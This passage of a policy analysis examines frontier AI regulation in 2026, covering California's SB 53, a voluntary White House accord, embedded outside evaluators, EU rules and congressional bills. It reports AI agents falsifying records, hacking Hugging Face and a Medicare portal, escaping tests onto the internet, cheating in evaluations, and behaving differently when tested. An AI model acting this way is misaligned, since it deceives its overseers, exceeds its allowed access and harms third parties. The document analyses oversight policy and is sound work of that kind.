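| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold where the law fully applies, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably matter more to them than the fine.

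Start-ups dispute that the revenue limit spares them the cost of complying, according to Lawfare, which recommends judging such laws by what developers experience. The compute threshold can also exclude capable models. Epoch AI's rough estimate implies that Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model that matched Grok 4's score, was trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a seventeenth of the threshold, so SB 53 would not cover the model however much its developer earned.

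SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the July attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack might qualify because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records, but a lawyer could argue that it did not raise the risk of catastrophe enough. Even if OpenAI had to report the attack, the public would not have seen the report, because the state keeps such reports confidential and will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

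A framework that a company writes for itself can also be hard to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If regulators accept this defense, a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one, even though a disclosure law should encourage precision.

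Anthropic keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so it can make ambitious promises in the policy and later withdraw them without breaking the law. Anthropic supported SB 53, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that transparency laws and similar steps "are not enough", though they had "felt like all that was possible".

### The White House Accord

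The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with six executives: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. They agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

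1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
2. **Internal checks.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **Outside audit.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
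4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

Banks divide responsibility for risk in a similar way. The design has merit because its controls cover training as well as deployment, so they would apply to unreleased models like the one behind the July attack. The fourth layer would also let an auditor go to the directors if managers ignored a warning.

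The Accord's weakness is enforcement. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company that breaks this "morally binding" agreement therefore risks harm to its reputation, and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine. If it publicly claimed to be keeping the Accord, it could face a deception case under consumer law, but only if someone discovered that the claim was false.

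None of the Accord's four layers limits the pace of development or sets an amount of computing power or a level of risk at which training must stop. A company can train as fast as it likes if it monitors its models and deals with the problems it finds. An auditor who found a serious flaw might cause a delay, but the company would decide how long the delay lasted.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. A body this senior could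 press companies to keep their promises, but the Accord contains nothing it can enforce.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Before the Accord, in 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, including outside security tests, protection of model weights and research on AI's risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

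A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the true figures may be higher. This is a weakness in the commitments as well as the scoring method, because outsiders could not tell whether a company that published nothing was protecting its weights. Anyone who scores the Accord in a year will have the same problem if companies keep their audits private.

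The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received Ds or worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Some readers will discount these grades because the institute campaigns for a halt, but in SaferAI's ranking too, even the best companies fall far short of what outside specialists want.

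### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators' access has improved more than anything else. Until recently, they usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses a lot because a model can do harm inside the company before release, much depends on the company's own procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

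METR began a broader assessment in February 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face. No law required Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part, but each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, along with work by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would examine different parts of the company's work. Apollo Research's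 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms for two of the four.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Overall risk, and how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Employee-like access for six people |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within agreed access |
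| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

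In September Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the Accord and left out Altman's earlier pledge. The pilot plausibly does fulfil the Accord, which is worded more weakly than Altman's pledge, so the Accord may have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep.

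Control over what Apollo can publish matters as much as its access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

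A review at Anthropic shows how much evidence such rules can keep from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious concern for anyone who wants to slow AI development. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR itself found hard. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

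METR was at least allowed to disclose that the removals had happened and how they affected its findings. Under the Accord, a company could meet its obligation with an audit that nobody outside ever sees.

### Incidents and delays

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models escaped from tests onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Five years ago, a software company would probably have handled most of these incidents privately with whoever it had harmed.

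Some disclosures came late. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Three months was a long time for the government not to know, because others could have used any way back in that the agent might have left.

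SB 53 would probably not have shortened the wait. The breach does not clearly fit any of the law's four categories, and Australia would not have learned anything from a report to California's emergency office. A stricter deadline would help if OpenAI knew about the breach early and kept quiet. If the company failed to notice the breach, as it failed to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, it needed better monitoring first.

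Other information became public without OpenAI disclosing it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Neither SB 53 nor the Accord would have required OpenAI to publish those warnings. SB 53 does protect employees who report certain catastrophic dangers, which makes reporting somewhat safer.

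A count of published incidents is a poor measure of which company is safest. OpenAI's total of 19 depends on how often its agents misbehaved, how many cases its monitors caught and how many it chose to publish. A company with no published cases could have excellent safeguards or very weak monitoring. If customers and politicians punish whoever publishes the most, companies will publish less.

### Differences between developers

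A common test avoids part of this problem. In early December, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents in 25 scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

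The worst model in the table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. All four developers signed the Accord, so a company's signature alone is weak evidence of how its models behave. Two of the models come from Google, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between Astra and Grok. A company can evidently sell a fairly honest model and a much less honest one at the same time, and an overall grade for the company would hide that difference.

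OpenAI has the best results, although it has also published the most serious incidents. Both can be true because Gray Swan tested models that customers can use, whereas the main model in the July attack was an internal one with weaker safeguards. Cheating in a test is also not the same as causing harm. The figures are most useful for comparing products people can buy, and are of little use for judging companies' internal models.

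### Did light regulation work?

Supporters of light regulation have a reasonable case. Within about five months, companies disclosed embarrassing failures, stopped some training, let in outside investigators and agreed to audits. Congress would have struggled to pass a law in that time. METR's February assessment also suggests that companies were not simply reacting to scandal.

The Medicare breach is hard to reconcile with this account. If reputation were enough to make a company disclose quickly, the Australian government would not have had to wait until September. The account also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered its evaluators less than Altman had promised, or why models from two signatories cheated in more than half of their runs. The companies also acted partly under legal pressure. Sanders was threatening legislation, California already had a law, and the same companies have had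 duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025.

Critics conclude that disclosure comes late, standards vary and no rule binds the least careful developers. The evidence for the first two claims is strong, but the third needs qualifying. xAI and Google are large enough to fall under SB 53, so even their least honest models come from companies already subject to a disclosure law. Such a law can require a company to describe its precautions without ensuring that they are adequate. The third claim is more accurate for developers below the law's thresholds, including some makers of strong open-weight models.

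The critics' view also doesn't explain why some companies did more than the law demanded. Companies let METR publish findings that embarrassed them, and Anthropic delayed a training run without an incident to prompt it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to lose commercially, disclosed much more than they had to. They may have hoped to head off stricter rules or win customers' trust, but light regulation is supposed to work partly through such motives.

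Nobody can say how 2026 would have gone under different rules, because there is no comparison case. No country has required approval for frontier training, and the American companies all work under much the same state laws, European requirements and voluntary commitments. SB 53 took effect in the year that AI agents became far more capable, so a rise or fall in incidents since then cannot show whether the law worked.

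Researchers could estimate how many incidents companies miss if outside evaluators independently searched the same records. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 cases, the evaluators find 20, and 10 cases are on both lists. The monitors caught half of what the evaluators found, so they probably caught about half of all the cases, which implies a total near 80. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate would be too low if some agents hid their actions well enough to fool both groups. METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run includes a search for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, so it could provide such figures if OpenAI lets METR publish them.

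## What binding rules short of a halt would change

Today, an evaluator who found that a company was missing half of its incidents could publish the figure only with the company's consent, and could not make the company fix the problem. Governments can change that without stopping AI development. They can require licences, order audits, block individual models, limit how fast capabilities grow, or make companies pay for the harm they cause.

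### Five legal tools

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. It has to show that the model is safe enough, so the government does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A licence to train would have covered the research model behind the July attack, but the regulator would have had to judge the training run before anyone knew what it would produce. A licence to release lets the regulator test a finished model, but it does not cover models that a company only uses in-house.

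Either kind of licence needs a capable regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the force of a required assessment depends on the capacity of the agency behind it, in this case CAISI. It adds that with about five frontier companies, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

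In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those risks, with protections against political favouritism. But such a system can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

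A mandatory audit can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. Judging the framework is much harder because the auditor needs an independent view of what adequate safety looks like. Audits mainly prevent companies from neglecting their promises or hiding that they have broken them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but no law requires the developers to act on the findings.

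A power to block leaves companies free to proceed until the government finds a problem with a particular model. It interferes less than licensing, but the government has to discover the danger and act before the damage happens. In July, a regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the attack on Hugging Face no sooner than OpenAI did.

Of these tools, only limits on capability growth would directly slow progress at the frontier. They could also prevent a company from automating its research faster than people can check the results. The regulator would need either a record of how companies use their chips or a reliable measure of capability, which can be difficult to find, as experience with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) has shown.

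Liability requires the least knowledge in advance, but it deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a $50 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would save society $100 million on average, so it is worth buying. But a company that could pay at most $20 billion in damages would save only $20 million on average, and a company worth $1 billion would save only $1 million, so neither would have a financial reason to buy it.

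Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, because insurers would charge careless companies more. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Otherwise, a company would have little reason to address dangers the rules don't cover.

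| Tool | What the regulator has to know | Large company | Start-up | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | What a model can do, before training or release | Delays to major models | Could run out of money while it waits | Could not realistically apply |
| Audit | What happens inside the company, and what good practice is | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Expensive relative to its income | Could not pay for one |
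| Power to block | That a particular model is dangerous, in time to act | Rare, but very costly | Could lose its only product | Cannot recall weights it has published |
| Growth limit | How capable models are, or how companies use their chips | Bears nearly all the burden | Little effect while it is behind the frontier | Little effect |
| Liability | Little in advance; a court has to establish the cause | Can pay, so has a reason to be careful | May go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid | May stop publishing for fear of a lawsuit |

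Exempting small developers removes most of the problems in the last two columns. But the rules would then not cover a dangerous system if a small developer could build one, which becomes more likely as training gets cheaper.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress put forward three serious bills on frontier AI in late 2026, none of which has become law. Rep. Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, and Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

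*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy |
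| Main requirement | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator chooses to set them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
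| What the government could stop | A dangerous model | Any release, by withholding approval | A dangerous model, at once; later, rapid growth in capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting the government order a general pause. Under it, CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing models, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is less clear whether CAISI could set the permitted growth at zero. A company would probably argue in court that a limit on growth does not authorise a stop.

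The draft's emergency power is narrower. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes it as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The government could have used it against the models behind the July attack, but it could not use the power to give safety researchers an extra year. Under the MONITOR Act, a government could pause releases across the industry by approving none of them, but companies could keep training models and using them in-house.

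The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the growth limits could not begin before mid-2028. If Christiano is right, superintelligence could have arrived by then. A new agency needs time to hire people and write standards, but Congress could let it adopt simple interim rules, such as Amodei's waiting period, much earlier.

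### What the FRONTIER Act's text reveals

The details of the FRONTIER Act show how much depends on definitions. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original with Trahan and others in July, but he has not formally joined the revision. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers by size:

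| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of compliance | The same, plus continuing assessment of whether its precautions are adequate |

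The requirements apply only to companies that meet both financial conditions, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing while it worked toward superintelligence would avoid the framework and the audit, however much computing it used. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan of this kind. Dropping the revenue condition would close this gap without affecting volunteers, who do not spend $1 billion.

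The regulator could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies from a regulator that wants more power. But as training methods improve, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below the thresholds.

The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass this test despite a considerable risk of catastrophe. Supporters of a halt would be unlikely to accept this standard, though it resembles Bostrom's way of deciding when to launch.

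Other parts of the bill are stronger than existing state laws. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the July attack. It also treats publishing a model's weights as a change that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Private verifiers would do the continuing assessments. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. But competition could also reward the most lenient verifier, as it did when banks chose which agencies would rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent this, the July bill would revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified prove to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier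 had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model's development as well as its release. A general pause would require such a finding for each company.

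### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already binding law. It requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, give technical information to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

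The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. It may need to do so for Kimi K2.5, which probably falls below this threshold too.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Almost no volunteer project would use close to that much compute to modify a large model.

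European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. They left the timetable for general-purpose models in place:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
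| 2 December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys, originally due in August 2027 |

The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, but it cannot order an American company to stop training. Most of the duties depend on a model being put on the market, so they might not cover a research model like the one behind the July attack.

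### Who makes the rules in the United States

Congress has spent more time arguing about whether to override state AI laws than about what should replace them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to forbid states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that a Senate committee then tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July, the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban.

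Supporters failed to add preemption to a defence bill later that year. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 took effect as planned in January.

In 2026, supporters of overriding state AI laws began to offer federal rules in exchange. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the draft would have left in place generally applicable laws and rules on how people use AI, but could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal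 framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful overall.

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were still considering a bill that would have created a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, all three leading bills left stronger state laws in place.

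The case for one national rule is partly about cost. Obernolte and his co-sponsors wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another argument is democratic. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, so a strict California law can limit what Texans may buy, although Texans had no vote on it. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts that state regulators lack.

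Supporters of a federal floor reply that Congress is slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They wanted the government to set standards and require independent audits, with states free to add more. So far, the evidence supports them. California had a disclosure law in force before the July attack, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress two months after the attack.

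The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier developers than for most businesses, because there are few of them, they employ many lawyers, and the California and New York laws require much the same things. The argument is stronger for everyday matters such as labelling AI-generated content, where thousands of small companies would have to follow every state's version. Mowshowitz would allow some preemption there but almost none for frontier safety. A reasonable compromise is for federal law to replace a state duty only where it imposes an equivalent one, so companies do not have to report the same incident in several formats.

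### What compliance costs

The available estimates suggest that disclosure rules cost frontier developers little relative to their revenue. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate the work that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would require, and got results from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. These are chatbot guesses rather than figures from company accounts, but even a cost ten times as high would be only about 1% of that revenue.

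The best-known larger estimate comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which calculated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, whose research the calculation used, objected that it applied the cost of rules for high-risk systems to far too many systems. The estimate also doesn't measure the cost of testing frontier models.

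Audits and outside evaluators would cost developers more than paperwork does. If a very large developer had to pay for 20 outside evaluators at $500,000 each, the bill would be $10 million a year, or 0.3% of the $3.3 billion that such a company would spend annually on AI development under the July FRONTIER Act's definition. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, a two-month wait for approval would cost $2 billion in sales. Supporters of pacing, though, see some of that delay as the purpose of the law.

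### What earlier regulation did to innovation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the most studied example of how binding rules might reduce investment. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect in May 2018. In a working paper that year, they found that, relative to the United States, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covers only the first months under the law, when investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

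Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study relies heavily on comparing the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could explain part of the fall.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers was 17% more concentrated, mostly to Google's benefit. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018.

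These results don't transfer directly to rules for frontier developers. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including someone who writes an app at home, while the American bills would exempt nearly every start-up. But the indirect effect suggested by the website study could still occur. If hospitals and banks feared liability, they might buy only from developers that had passed a federal audit, and an exempt start-up would lose customers because it hadn't passed one. Letting small developers volunteer for a subsidised audit would help.

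French labour law is a closer comparison in one respect, because its rules become much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below the limit innovated less, apparently to avoid growing past it. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%. AI developers might likewise keep their training runs just under 10²⁶ operations. That would slow some of them, but it could also push them toward methods that produce stronger models with less compute, and a compute threshold cannot measure that improvement.

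The closest evidence on licensing comes from American medical devices. Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the next. Regulators had to work out how to judge the first device, and later applicants benefited. AI licensing could similarly delay the leading developer and help its followers catch up, rather than protect incumbents. However, Stern also found that small companies were less likely to be first in new device markets.

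### Regulatory capture

Sacks worries that large companies will write rules to keep smaller ones out. Thresholds in the billions of dollars make that difficult, but large companies can also benefit from weak rules that forestall stronger ones. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to block than it is today. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed considerably stronger principles. The change is welcome, but it shows why lawmakers should judge a company's bill by its text rather than by the company's reputation.

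Another danger of regulating so few companies is that the regulator would depend on them for information, expertise and perhaps its staff's next jobs, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Putting government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would reduce its dependence on company reports, but Karpf's objection about pay would apply to the evaluators too. Congress could pay them competitive salaries and make them wait before joining a company they had inspected. It could also require them to publish their reasons for approving a model, so that outside researchers could notice if standards weakened.
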